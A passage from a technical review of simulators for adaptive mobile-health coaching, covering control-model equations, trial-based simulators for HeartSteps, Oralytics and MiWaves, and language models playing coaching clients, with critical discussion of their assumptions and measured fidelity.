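The target in Just Walk is 10,000 steps a day, or 3,000 above the person's starting level if they cannot reach 10,000. The controller is a "hybrid" because it combines continuous quantities, such as steps, with a fixed set of goals and an if/then rule for points. Once the user can sustain the behaviour, the controller changes the penalties and gradually reduces the rewards.

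*Data-Driven Mobile Health* (2025) builds such a controller on the ARX model of one Just Walk participant. It tests the controller first on a simulated user who follows the controller's own model exactly, then on users who differ from it randomly, and the controller worked in both cases. El Mistiri, Rivera and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control Strategies for Optimized mHealth Interventions for Physical Activity*, compared several strategies on the tank model, and Cevallos and colleagues tested theirs on one participant's ARX model. These results all come from simulation, and they show that the controller reaches the target if people respond roughly as the model predicts. A controller can tolerate large errors in the size of effects and still fail because the model's structure is wrong, for example if goals that are too high make people give up and the model omits this.

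A trial called YourMove, which was under way in 2025, tests the approach with people. According to its protocol, *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*, participants first wear a fitness watch for 10 days without goals. They then receive goals and points on a preset schedule with 22-day cycles, and the researchers use data from this phase to estimate a model for each person. In the third phase, the goals begin to respond to how the person is doing.

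### Habit, and what remains when coaching stops

A stable linear tank model cannot represent a lasting change, because every tank drains back to its starting level when goals and points return to their old levels. Coaching must therefore continue for the simulated user to maintain the new behaviour. Hekler and colleagues plan for a programme that never formally ends but contacts the user less often when the user does well.

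Habit could make a change last. Psychologists describe it as automaticity: after many repetitions in the same context, such as a walk after lunch, the context itself triggers the behaviour. If H is automaticity as a share of its ceiling, a common form for the effect of one repetition is

H′ = H + k·(1 − H).

Each repetition adds less to habit strength than the one before. Phillippa Lally and colleagues examined this curve in 2010 with 96 volunteers, who for 12 weeks repeated an eating, drinking or exercise behaviour of their choice after the same daily cue and rated how automatic it felt. The curve fitted well for 39 of them. Their median time to reach 95 per cent of the ceiling was 66 days, which corresponds to k ≈ 0.044 for daily repetition. Times ranged from 18 to 254 days (k ≈ 0.15 to 0.012), and the longest are extrapolations beyond the end of the study.

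To simulate what happens after coaching, a designer also needs a rate δ at which a missed day weakens the habit, so that H′ = (1 − δ)·H. Suppose the simulator has habit but no motivation, and the chance of walking on any day is simply H. The average daily change is then

H·k·(1 − H) − (1 − H)·δ·H = (k − δ)·H·(1 − H),

and its sign depends only on whether k or δ is larger. Take a user whose habit is at half its ceiling when the coaching stops, with k = 0.044. If δ is 0.02, her chance of walking rises to about 81 per cent over the next 60 days without any help. If δ is 0.07, it falls to about 17 per cent. Lally and colleagues found that a single missed day made little difference, but their study did not follow people through weeks without the behaviour, so it cannot settle the value of δ. The gap resembles the missing recovery rate for habituation.

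In a simulator with motivation but no habit, the extra motivation from coaching fades steadily once coaching stops. If its time constant is 14 days, 12 per cent is left after a month, however long the coaching lasted. Stopping always lowers motivation, so the policy keeps sending prompts. A simulator with habit alone and a small δ leads to the opposite policy, which is to get as many repetitions as possible early on, with heavy rewards if necessary, and then stop. The equation omits the loss of autonomy that self-determination theory predicts from such rewards. A combined model also has to specify the cue. If the user has learned to walk when her phone buzzes, the habit loses its trigger when the app stops sending prompts.

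### Theory-based structure or a black box

Control-engineering models can also omit psychological variables. *Model Predictive Control approach to adaptive messaging intervention for physical activity* (2021) fits a model that predicts a person's steps in each 15-minute interval from the steps and messages of the previous 75 minutes. A controller then uses the model to decide which message to send and when. Such a model may capture the immediate response to a message well, but its 75-minute window is too short to represent confidence that grows or declines over weeks.

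The case for theory is strongest when data are scarce, because theory rules out patterns that a flexible model would fit to noise. Freigoun compared four models on two Just Walk participants, using daily figures recovered from published graphs. The held-out period was about four weeks.

| Model | A, held-out days | A, all days | B, held-out days | B, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX | 16.2% | 26.9% | 48.7% | 40.4% |
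| Flexible model with hidden states | 11.1% | 30.5% | −1.8% | 34.9% |
| Same, limited to stable, damped responses | 25.6% | 35.5% | 53.1% | 41.4% |
| Three-tank model from the theory | 32.2% | 19.9% | 73.7% | 41.5% |

The theory-based model predicted the held-out days best for both people, but for participant A it had the worst fit over the whole period. Much of the improvement has little to do with psychology. For participant B, ruling out unstable and oscillating responses raised the held-out fit from below zero to 53 per cent before the theory was added. Two people are too few to show that the theory generally helps.

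A more basic objection is that a verbal theory can be turned into many different sets of equations. Cevallos and colleagues and Freigoun start from the same theory, but Cevallos and colleagues route goals through a separate tank for cues to action, while Freigoun lets goals act on behaviour directly. *A computational cognitive model of self-efficacy and daily adherence in mHealth* formalizes self-efficacy in another way, in a model of adherence in 28-day programmes. Good predictions of steps therefore support one set of equations, and only indirectly the theory behind it.

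Step counts cannot determine all of a model's parameters. Freigoun proves that when behaviour is the only state measured, infinitely many parameter values produce the same steps. For example, halving the effect of self-efficacy on walking and doubling every input to self-efficacy changes no prediction about steps. One could also relabel self-efficacy as "frustration" and reverse the signs. This ambiguity is harmless for a policy that sets goals and is rewarded for steps, because all these versions predict the same steps for the same goals. It matters if the reward includes the person's confidence, or if the app adds an action meant to change confidence directly, such as a reminder of past successes.

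Measuring self-efficacy as well would remove part of the ambiguity. Just Walk asked participants every day how confident they were of meeting the goal, but Cevallos and colleagues report difficulty measuring this reliably. They instead use goal attainment to indicate when a goal may have been too high. Goal attainment can show that a user fell short, but not whether she has lost confidence or just had a busy day.

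## Building a simulator from trial data

Just Walk's researchers could fit a control model to each person because they had designed 12 weeks of goals and rewards for that purpose. Most teams have to build their simulator from an earlier trial with a different aim. The statistician Susan Murphy's group at Harvard has developed a procedure for this. Trella and colleagues set it out as guidelines while preparing Oralytics, and Gazi and colleagues expanded it into a framework called the JITAI-Twin, a "digital twin" of the population an app serves.

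### From one trial to the next

1. The team draws a causal graph of the coming trial, with an arrow for each effect it expects, such as from a suggestion to the step count. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the effect is weak or absent.
2. It finds the earlier data that most resemble what the coming trial will record.
3. It looks for mismatches between those data and the coming trial, such as a new type of message, and fills the gaps with values that experts find plausible. Statisticians call this imputation.
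4. It fits an outcome model to each earlier participant. The model predicts the reward from the person's state and the app's action, and adds random noise of about the size in the data.
5. It makes several variants of the simulator in which the uncertain values are larger or smaller.
6. In every variant, it draws simulated participants from the fitted models with replacement and runs the whole trial with each candidate algorithm, usually a hundred times or more.
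7. It deploys the algorithm that does best across the variants and uses the new data to update the simulator.

Fitting a model to each participant preserves the differences between people without assuming how those differences are distributed. But the simulated population then contains only the kinds of people who took part in the earlier trial. If that trial had 40 participants, a simulated trial of 120 contains about three copies of each. Gazi and colleagues therefore advise teams not to remove participants who lost interest or left gaps in their records, because these participants may benefit most from a good algorithm.

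Before the trial, the team can check whether the simulator reproduces the averages and variation in the earlier data, preferably in records held out from fitting. The coming trial is the real test, but as Gazi and colleagues point out, its data arrive too late to improve the simulator for that trial.

### HeartSteps V2: replayed days and a dosage variable

Data from the first version of HeartSteps (V1) were a good starting point for simulating the second (V2), because V1 had randomized its suggestions. But the two trials differed considerably. V1 enrolled sedentary adults in Michigan, and V2 enrolled people with high blood pressure in Seattle. The Jawbone wristband that counted steps in V1 was no longer available, so V2 used a Fitbit watch. The V2 algorithm also took into account how much people used the app, which V1 had not measured, so the simulator had to generate those values.

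The V2 simulator uses fitted models for the step count in the 30 minutes after each decision and for such missing variables. It replays the rest from V1 records, so a simulated user passes through the same sequence of places and weather as a V1 participant. This preserves realistic patterns over time, but the algorithm's suggestions cannot change the sequence. Gazi and colleagues justify replaying these states by arguing that digital interventions have little immediate effect on them compared with random variation. That is obviously true of the weather, but less clearly so of recent activity, which suggestions are supposed to change.

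The V2 algorithm itself does consider after-effects. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, summarize the history of messages in a single number, the dosage X. At each decision point it fades by a fixed proportion, and a message adds 1:

X′ = λX + 1 after a message, and X′ = λX after none.

Dosage stands in for burden and habituation. A suggestion is worth sending if its immediate effect on steps exceeds

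γ · [V(λX) − V(λX + 1)],

where V(X) is the expected later reward at dosage X. The difference in brackets is what the user's future loses through one more message. To calculate V, the algorithm uses a simplified Markov decision process in which messages change only the dosage and the rest of the context varies at random. This proxy is a compromise between a bandit and a full planner, which would have to learn how messages affect every part of the state.

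The V1 data contain little information about low dosages. With λ = 0.95 and V1's 60 per cent chance of a suggestion at each of five daily decision points, dosage rises to about 12 within two weeks and then mostly stays between 9 and 15. A policy that sends one suggestion a day would keep dosage between about 3 and 5. V1 participants passed through that range in their first two days, when the app was also new to them, so the effect of low dosage is confounded with that of novelty.

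### Oralytics: brushing data without messages

The Oralytics team could use only data from ROBAS 2, an earlier study of 32 people who received no messages. Participants skipped 38 per cent of their twice-daily brushing windows.

Trella and colleagues first fitted one model to all participants, but its simulated users were too similar to each other and too regular from day to day. They then fitted a separate zero-inflated Poisson model to each participant. This model first draws whether the person intends to brush and, if so, draws a duration from a Poisson distribution. Because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, the simulated durations still varied too little for irregular brushers. The final simulator also uses two hurdle models, which have a separate parameter for the variance. In the main version, the Poisson model predicted best for 14 participants and a hurdle model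 for 18.

The fitted users missed 40 per cent of their brushing windows and brushed for an average of 131 seconds when they brushed, compared with 138 seconds in the data. The models underestimated how unpredictable these durations are. A statistic that compares actual with predicted variation, and should be about 1, was 3.6. Trella and colleagues describe this result as close to 1, which overstates the fit.

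To simulate messages, the team had to impute their effects. The team wanted a message to matter no more than ordinary influences on brushing, such as the time of day or how long the person brushed the day before. They also wanted its effect to vary between people about as much as the effects of those influences do. They therefore took the absolute size of each ordinary influence in each participant's model and used the average as the effect of a message, both on whether people brush and on how long.

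The first rule sensibly guards against wishful thinking, but the calculation probably overstates the effect. With only 56 brushing windows per person, a fitted influence will differ from zero by chance even if the true influence is zero. Taking absolute values makes these errors positive, so they don't cancel out in the average.

The team compared six algorithms in four variants of the simulator. Brushing habits either stayed stable or changed with the day in the study, and the effect of a message either varied between individuals or was the same for everyone with the same type of model. The algorithms predicted rewards with either a linear model or a zero-inflated Poisson model, and they learned from each user separately, from groups of four or from all 72 simulated participants together. The linear model that learned from all participants had the highest average in all four variants. It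 beat the linear model that learned from each user separately by 4 to 6 seconds per brushing window, but it beat the Poisson model that learned from all participants by only about half a second, roughly the size of the standard error.

These results support pooling data across users in a small, noisy trial. They cannot show whether a bandit is good enough, because the only history that affects simulated users is their own recent brushing, and they never tire of messages. The algorithm's reward later included a penalty for burden.

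Trella and colleagues also found that candidate algorithms hardly needed to learn when their starting estimates came from ROBAS 2, because the simulated users were built from the same data. Gazi and colleagues recommend splitting the data to avoid this, but with 32 participants, that leaves about 16 for the starting estimates and 16 for the simulated users.

### MiWaves: effects raised by hand

MiWaves is an app that aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. Its algorithm decides twice a day for 30 days whether to send a message. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm ran in a trial with 122 participants from March to May 2024. The reward measures engagement. It is 0 if users ignore the app, 1 if they browse it, 2 if they complete a check-in, and 3 if they also report having thought about or used an idea from the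 messages.

The simulator, which Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, describe in detail, comes from SARA, a 30-day study of 70 young people. SARA sent at most one message a day, with a probability of 50 per cent, and its messages encouraged people to complete surveys about substance use. To make its records resemble MiWaves data, the team had to make many adjustments:

- SARA participants reported their cannabis use once a week from memory, and 55 per cent of the daily values were missing. The team removed everyone with more than 20 unknown days, which left 42 of the 70.
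- It assigned a third of each day's cannabis use to the morning and two thirds to the evening, then raised both by half because MiWaves would recruit heavier users.
- SARA had no equivalent of a reward of 3, so the team changed half of the 2s to 3s at random. In the simulator, whether someone makes use of the messages is therefore close to a coin toss.

The exclusions go against later advice from Gazi and colleagues, and the simulator probably underrepresents the users an engagement algorithm most needs to reach.

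The team then fitted a 48-weight model to each participant, using about 10 to 29 days of data. They describe these models as overfit and accept this because the models also capture the noise. Half of the weights describe how the person responds to a message. In the pooled SARA data, no such response was statistically significant, and the main estimate was slightly negative (−0.20, standard error 0.33).

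Researchers can't show that an algorithm learns whom to message if messages have almost no effect. Ghosh and colleagues therefore kept the fitted responses for a "minimal" variant, with an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations, and created two stronger ones. They rearranged each user's weights so that a message always makes a reward of 0 less likely, because they believed a message's immediate effect is never negative. They then scaled the weights to give effects of about 0.15 and 0.3. The differences between simulated users still come from the SARA models, so scaling up the weights also magnifies those models' errors.

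Ghosh and colleagues added what they call habituation in a similar way. Dosage in MiWaves is a weighted average of the last six decisions, where the most recent counts for 25 per cent and the oldest for 10 per cent. A higher dosage makes low rewards more likely. This effect is closer to burden, because it reduces engagement whether or not the app sends another message. After three days without messages, dosage is zero and the user has fully recovered. With the HeartSteps formula and λ = 0.95, about 17 per cent of a message's contribution would remain after a week.

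reBandit, the algorithm for MiWaves, estimates an average response for the population and a personal deviation for each user. The table compares its average total reward over 60 decisions with that of sending messages at random half the time.

| Effect of a message | Habituation | reBandit | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | None | 128.5 | 127.8 | 0.7 |
| Minimal | High, in all users | 119.6 | 110.3 | 9.3 |
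| High | None | 132.3 | 131.1 | 1.2 |
| High | High, in all users | 121.2 | 115.4 | 5.8 |

Even when messages have a strong effect, reBandit gains almost nothing over random sending unless the designers add habituation. A simpler algorithm that treats all users alike comes within a point of reBandit in all four rows, so little of the advantage comes from personalization.

A rough calculation explains the pattern. Random sending produces about 30 messages, and with minimal effects, high habituation lowers its total by 17.5 points, or about 0.6 per message. Each message's immediate benefit is only about 0.12 points if the standard deviation of the reward is about one, so the best policy is to send as little as possible. At MiWaves' minimum sending probability of 20 per cent, a policy sends 18 fewer messages than random sending and gains between 8 and 9 points, close to the 9.3 in the table.

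### Why motivational dynamics end up among the assumptions

| Simulator | Estimated from data | Borrowed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps V2 | Each V1 participant's steps after a decision | The sequence of places and weather from V1 | Values for app use; that the new population responds like the old one; that suggestions do not change the replayed context |
| Oralytics | Each ROBAS 2 participant's brushing without messages | The size of a message's effect, from other influences on brushing | That messages help, and that users do not tire of them |
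| MiWaves | Each SARA participant's engagement and response to survey messages | Daily records of app use, surveys and cannabis use from SARA | Stronger effects of messages; the size of habituation; recovery within three days |

Everyday behaviour is in the first column because every study records it. Motivational dynamics are mostly in the last, partly because the source trials lasted only four to six weeks, which is too short to observe slow changes in motivation. ROBAS 2 also sent no messages, so its brushing data cannot be used to estimate how quickly people tire of them. In trials that did send messages, such as HeartSteps V1, the steady rate makes it hard to separate habituation from the effect of time in the study.

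Statistical power is another obstacle. Habituation here means a weaker response to repeated messages. Estimating this change in an effect takes far more data than estimating the effect itself, which was already too small to detect in SARA.

At least one assumption was avoidable, though. SARA randomized whether each participant received a message on a given day, so the number of messages in the previous three days varied at random. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the high-habituation variant implies that messages on all three days lower engagement by about 0.3 points. Data from 42 people over four weeks might just be enough to show whether the effect is that large. The estimate would be imprecise and would apply to survey messages, but it would give the range of variants some basis in data.

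### Sensitivity variants and their limits

The method deals with such assumptions by varying them. Ghosh and colleagues combined three sizes of message effect with five settings for habituation: none, low in half of the users, low in all, high in half, and high in all. If one algorithm performs best in all 15 variants, the team can choose it without knowing which variant is most realistic. reBandit performed about as well as the alternatives or better in every variant, so it was a defensible choice for the trial.

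MiWaves also shows why a simulator has to be more accurate for training a policy than for comparing algorithms. With minimal message effects and low habituation in all users, each message brings about 0.12 points and reduces later engagement by about 0.09, so on average it is worth sending. With high habituation, the reduction is 0.6 and the message is not worth sending. The habituation level, which the designers chose, therefore determines whether the best policy sends messages often or hardly at all.

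Gazi and colleagues require every variant to meet "matching conditions", such as a realistic amount of variation between people. These conditions can exclude implausible simulators only where there is real data to compare them with. Teams have data on how much brushing varies but not on how fast irritation fades, so a variant with the wrong recovery rate can pass every check. The number of variants also doesn't indicate how likely each one is, so an algorithm that wins in 12 of 15 could still be the wrong choice if one of the other three is closest to reality.

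Variants also share any structure the designers didn't think to change. In all the MiWaves variants with habituation, users recover within three days and nobody leaves the study. The weights in the dosage formula add up to 1, so each message has about the same total negative effect, regardless of earlier messages. Spacing messages out therefore has almost no benefit, whereas in StepCountJITAI it raised the number of steps by about 75 per cent. reBandit handles delayed effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every message it sends, which is almost exactly the right correction for this kind of simulated user. The variants test reBandit with larger and smaller negative effects, but not with users whose fatigue builds up differently.

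Updating the simulator after each trial should gradually replace assumptions with estimates. The Oralytics trial, which ended in 2024, provides data on responses to real messages, so designers of the next simulator no longer have to infer the messages' effect from the time of day. But teams also revise their apps between trials. The next version of HeartSteps aims to improve people's feelings about physical activity, but earlier trials did not measure those feelings. Designers have to infer them from how much people walked with and without a suggestion, so the simulator's most important motivational variable again starts as an assumption.

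## Language models as simulated coaching clients

When no earlier trial shows how people respond to a new kind of coaching, designers can simulate the user with a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including many accounts of people trying to quit smoking or exercise more, so a model can produce a plausible reaction to almost any message without a fitted equation for each effect. The designers only have to write a *prompt* that describes the person and the situation.

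A language model can simulate a client reaction that is plausible but wrong. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reactions are accurate enough to train a coaching policy.

### Predicting one response at a time

Albers and colleagues had data from four earlier studies in which an app coached people to quit smoking or improve their mental well-being. In the study on human feedback, for example, the state consists of how important it is to a smoker to prepare for quitting, how confident she is that she can, and how much she would like feedback from a human coach. The action is to give this feedback or not, and the reward is the effort she then puts into a preparatory activity, on a scale from 0 to 10.

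The prompts described the study from the user's point of view, gave the state and the action, and asked for either the reward or the next state. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each prompt and ran them on five open-weight models. They also asked human raters, recruited partly from a student pool, to make the same predictions, to see whether any failures were specific to language models.

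The first use they tested was learning a starting policy for a new app. They generated 500 samples for each action, learned a policy from the samples, and ran it on simulated users fitted to the real data.

| Study | Actions | Real samples | Policies learned from generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive messages for quitting smoking | 5 | 2,366 | Better than the worst possible policy, but well below the best |
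| Activities for quitting smoking | 14 | 1,710 | Better than random choice and than fixed rules alone, but below the best |
| Human feedback for quitting smoking | 2 | 2,326 | Better than the worst possible policy; one model, Llama-3.3-70B, came close to the best |
| Coping challenges for well-being | 4 | 5,199 | Better than random choice; only Llama-3.3-70B beat fixed rules alone |

"Fixed rules" here means a policy that uses only the known parts of the problem, such as which challenges the user has already completed, and does not predict her behaviour. The results are modest. In two of the studies, the baseline is the worst possible policy, which random choice would also beat. The one near-optimal policy came from the simplest problem, a choice between two actions in each of 12 states.

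The second use was to estimate the rewards and state transitions themselves, which a simulator needs. The best models were usually more accurate than simple guesses, such as assuming that all next states are equally likely. In the study of persuasive messages, however, only one model was more accurate than the simple guesses, and the human raters were less accurate. In the studies of activities and coping challenges, no model predicted the transitions as well as the raters did. Errors in the transitions matter more for coaching simulators than errors in the immediate reward, because motivational dynamics are part of the transitions.

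Estimates from 40 to 200 real samples per action were more accurate than those from any model or from the raters. Generating more samples did not close the gap, since accuracy hardly improved beyond about 200 generated samples per action. Participants in the first HeartSteps trial received about 4,700 notifications in total, and a team with that much data has little need of a language model to estimate the immediate response to a message. The Oralytics team, which had brushing records but no messages, could have used generated samples to get a second estimate of the effect it had to impute.

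Adding five to ten real examples to the prompt generally improved the estimated transitions. Longer prompts and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect, but paraphrasing the prompt changed the results noticeably, so Albers and colleagues recommend using several paraphrases. They expect little improvement from better models because the best ones already match human raters. That argument is weak because the raters' guesses are not an upper limit, and in two of the studies some models' policies scored slightly higher than the policy learned from the raters. All five models also date from 2024.

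### Profiles and stages of readiness

A simulated coaching client must remain the same person over many turns, which is usually achieved by putting a profile in the prompt. In *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, Yun, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such profiles to test two coaching chatbots. For sleep coaching, they took the age group, weight category, personality scores and recorded sleep of 68 real people and had a language model add a main concern, goals and barriers. For diabetes coaching, they used the records of 345 patients to create 200 profiles, each with a specific barrier to healthy behaviour.

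Experts who reviewed 25 of the diabetes conversations judged the clients consistent in 92 per cent of cases and found that all of them displayed the intended barrier. A profile can therefore control what a client talks about, but it does not determine how the client changes. Yun and colleagues call realistic behaviour change an open question, giving the examples of users who ignore the advice and users who falsely claim to have followed it.

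Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, add rules for change within a conversation. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them. After each counsellor turn, the simulator goes through four steps:

1. It updates the client's stage. In *precontemplation*, the client denies or plays down the problem. She moves to *contemplation*, where she recognises it but hesitates, only if the counsellor mentions the particular reason that motivates her. She reaches *preparation*, where she discusses plans, once the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs that hold her back.
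2. It draws a type of reply, such as denying, hesitating or accepting.
3. If the reply needs a fact about the client, it selects one from the profile.
4. The language model writes the reply.

The probabilities in the second step are the average of the language model's estimates and the frequencies with which clients in 86 real sessions gave each type of reply at the same stage and level of receptivity (on a scale from 1 to 5). Averaging corrects only half of the model's bias. If unreceptive clients deny the problem in 40 per cent of their turns and the model's estimate is 10 per cent, the simulated client denies it in 25 per cent. The frequencies from the real sessions are also uncertain, because GPT-4 labelled the sessions and its receptivity scores were right about 80 per cent of the time.

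Yang and colleagues found in automatic and expert evaluations that these clients were more consistent with their profiles than clients from four simpler methods. A useful simulator needs this consistency, but a client can follow its profile perfectly and still respond to coaching as no real person would.

### Evoke-Sim: controlling what the client can reveal

A language model with a client profile in its prompt tends to give the profile's contents away. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Evoke-Sim, a simulator for testing chatbots that counsel smokers. It covers one task of motivational interviewing, *evoking*, in which the counsellor brings out the client's mixed feelings and then strengthens the wish to change.

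The 83 profiles come from conversations between real smokers and an earlier chatbot. Each lists the smoker's background, motivations, barriers and possible next steps. The prompt initially contains only the background. A separate set of rules adds at most one item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks for that kind of item at a suitable stage. The language model therefore cannot disclose a listed motivation before the rules add it to the prompt.

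The conversation has three stages. The first lasts until the client has expressed at least one motivation and one barrier. In the second, the simulator tracks a *change score*, which is the number of the client's last ten labelled statements that favour change minus the number that oppose it. The third stage begins when the score reaches 3, and the counsellor succeeds if the client then commits to a next step.

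The client also breaks off the conversation if the counsellor has not brought out both sides within ten client turns, or keeps pressing for a commitment too early. It also leaves if the change score falls to a floor that depends on how the real smoker rated her confidence, her readiness and the importance of quitting, each from 0 to 10. The floor is −3 if these ratings add up to 8 or less and −6 if they add up to 19 or more, so less motivated clients leave sooner.

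Zhu and colleagues compared Evoke-Sim with clients that had the full profile in the prompt from the start. Three chatbots counselled both kinds of client, and the language model GPT-5.2 played every client and counsellor.

| Counsellor | Profile-only clients who commit | Evoke-Sim clients who commit | Final change score, profile-only | Final change score, Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 4.7 | −2.0 |
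| General motivational interviewing | 94% | 23% | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| Designed for evoking | 100% | 99% | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Even a chatbot counsellor designed to argue with people and violate the method nearly always succeeds with profile-only clients. Agreeable clients also inflate the counsellor's grade. An automated rating gave the confrontational counsellor 3.9 out of 5 for encouraging talk of change with profile-only clients, but 1.1 with Evoke-Sim clients.

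Evoke-Sim separates the counsellors much better, but this does not make its clients realistic. The zero in the first row largely follows from a rule that makes the client refuse or raise a barrier whenever the counsellor confronts or persuades. The 99 per cent in the last row is also hard to interpret, because that counsellor receives the internal signals that Evoke-Sim uses to run the conversation, which a real smoker's counsellor would not have.

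Zhu and colleagues also found that Evoke-Sim clients invented facts in 47 per cent of their turns and profile-only clients in 55 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the real smokers. The smokers' figure is low partly because the researchers had extracted the profiles from the smokers' own conversations. Real people also mention things that no short profile contains, so an invented detail is not always a fault, but it is one if the client makes up a motivation and the counsellor gets credit for evoking it.

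Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator covers only one counselling task, one habit and text conversations, and that other experts might divide the task into different stages. They also say further studies must establish whether success with Evoke-Sim predicts success with people.

### Equations for the state, text for the words

In Evoke-Sim, the client's words determine the number that represents her motivation. Karine and Marlin reverse this in two 2025 papers that extend StepCountJITAI, their simulator of habituation and disengagement risk. In these extensions, equations update the user's state, and text describes part of it.

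Both papers add a variable for whether the user can walk that day, which the coaching algorithm cannot observe. The variable switches between "can walk" and "cannot walk" with fixed probabilities. In the first paper, *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy*, each time the user becomes unable to walk, the simulator gives one of 20 reasons that ChatGPT wrote in advance, such as a twisted ankle. The second, *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, uses 500 descriptions for each condition. Karine and Marlin classified 100 of these descriptions without seeing the labels, and all 100 classifications matched the intended condition.

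While the simulation runs, a language model works on the coach's side rather than playing the user. It checks each message the algorithm proposes against the user's latest description and blocks the message if the user seems unable to walk. This matters because, in the second paper, a message to a user who cannot walk raises her risk of disengaging. At the higher of two settings, three such messages in a row make a user with no initial risk drop out.

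This division of labour lets designers inspect and vary the motivational dynamics, and it prevents an eloquent reply from suddenly making a user more motivated. But the text can only convey what the designers connect to it. In the second paper, the text depends only on whether the user can walk, so a user who no longer responds to any message may still report that she feels motivated. An algorithm could not learn to recognise habituation from this text.

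Some descriptions also don't fit a simple division between people who can walk and people who cannot. One of the 20 reasons for being unable to walk was "dealing with anxiety". The language model allowed the message on the grounds that a suitable one might help. Karine and Marlin count this as an error, although a human coach might have done the same.

The results show how strongly the equations still determine which system looks best. In the second paper, users cannot walk on about 25 or 38 per cent of days in two scenarios, and on 5 or 9 per cent in the other two. With the filter in place, users took more steps in total in the first two scenarios. The bandit algorithm sends too many messages, and each one the filter blocks gives the user a rest that reduces habituation. Karine and Marlin suggest that this may also explain why the most accurate filter, which was right 99.9 per cent of the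 time, earned less than one that was right 88 per cent of the time. Most of the less accurate filter's mistakes were blocking messages it should have let through.

### Clients who agree too readily

Excessive agreement has the best evidence of the suspected faults of language-model clients. The profile-only clients in Zhu and colleagues' experiment not only committed after a hostile conversation but also disclosed up to 20 per cent of their motivations, barriers and next steps within the first few turns, far more than real smokers did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in customer service. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its turns were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 and 29 per cent for real customers. This is probably because developers train chatbots to be helpful and compliant, which most real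 clients are not.

Counsellors who practised with simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) asked for more resistance and ambivalence, because most of the patients seemed ready to change. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes existing simulated clients as too open, receptive and emotionally stable, and bases its own simulated clients on a theory of how clients resist.

Telling the model to be resistant can create the opposite fault. According to *PatientAct* (2026), clients with a fixed "resistant" style resist whether the therapist is empathic or dismissive. A novice counsellor in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) described a simulated patient as stuck "in a loop" of refusal. A client who always refuses is as useless for choosing a coaching policy as one who always agrees, because no action changes the outcome. Real resistance varies with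 the topic and trust. A client may talk freely about poor sleep but avoid childhood memories until she knows the therapist better.

These measurements concern single conversations, and it is less certain whether simulated users also change too quickly from one session to the next. In one example from Albers and colleagues, a smoker's rating of the importance of preparing to quit rises from 0 to 4 after one activity and one feedback message, and her confidence and her view of feedback also improve. This is only one example, and the study's error measure cannot show whether the pattern is general because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If simulated users do generally change too quickly, a policy could learn to please them instead of helping real clients. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of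 simulator affects an assistant trained on it.

### Too little variation between people

The broadest measurement of variation comes from outside coaching. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 language-model simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and found a large gap in their range of behaviour. The simulators missed some common behaviours and added others that real users did not show. Combining two simulators with complementary strengths was a first step towards narrowing the gap.

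Yun and colleagues measured a related problem in health coaching. When they gave the model only demographic details, the simulated patients had too many barriers of physical capability and of conscious motivation, such as beliefs and intentions, and too few from their social or physical surroundings. A policy trained on these patients would probably rely too much on persuasion and do too little for people who lack time, money or support.

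Designers can correct the mix by drawing the barriers from real data, as Yun and colleagues did for their full profiles. But clients with different profiles may still not differ realistically in how they respond to coaching. If all simulated clients react to a reminder in much the same way, an algorithm that learns individual differences will seem wasted effort.

### Boredom and dropout

There are good reasons to suspect that users simulated by language models do not get bored over several weeks, but these experiments are too short to show boredom. The sleep-coaching conversations lasted ten turns, and those with Evoke-Sim averaged between 18 and 34 turns in a single session. Albers and colleagues did predict changes over several days, but one step at a time. Their prompts for the human-feedback study contain the user's three ratings but no count of earlier messages, so the prompt is the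 same for a user's first message and her fortieth if the ratings are equal.

A designer could add the message history to the prompt, but the model's responsiveness to the messages would not necessarily fade at the same rate as a person's. The decline in responsiveness in the first HeartSteps trial could serve as a benchmark.

A language model replies whenever it is prompted, so a simulated client never drops out unless somebody programs the departure. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a session ends when the counsellor stops persuading, when the client accepts a plan or after 100 turns, so a client who has had enough cannot leave. Evoke-Sim and StepCountJITAI let users leave, but at thresholds that the designers set by rule and did not fit to real dropout rates.

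Real users also tend to leave without an explanation. In the second of Karine and Marlin's papers, the simulated users always report when they become unable to walk, but on days when they remain well they send a new description only 30 per cent of the time. Karine and Marlin point out that real participants may be least likely to answer when something serious has happened. An algorithm trained on these simulated users could therefore interpret silence from a person in trouble as a sign that nothing has changed.

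## Training and selecting a policy in simulation

A language model can play a believable client for one conversation, but choosing a coaching policy requires comparing consequences over months. Liu and colleagues recently used a simulator based on trial data to make that choice for ADAPT, a trial for cardiac patients. ADAPT's algorithm will decide 12 times a week whether to send an activity suggestion, but it will learn only once a week how the patient feels about being active. They used the simulator to find out which version of the algorithm could connect its decisions to those feelings.

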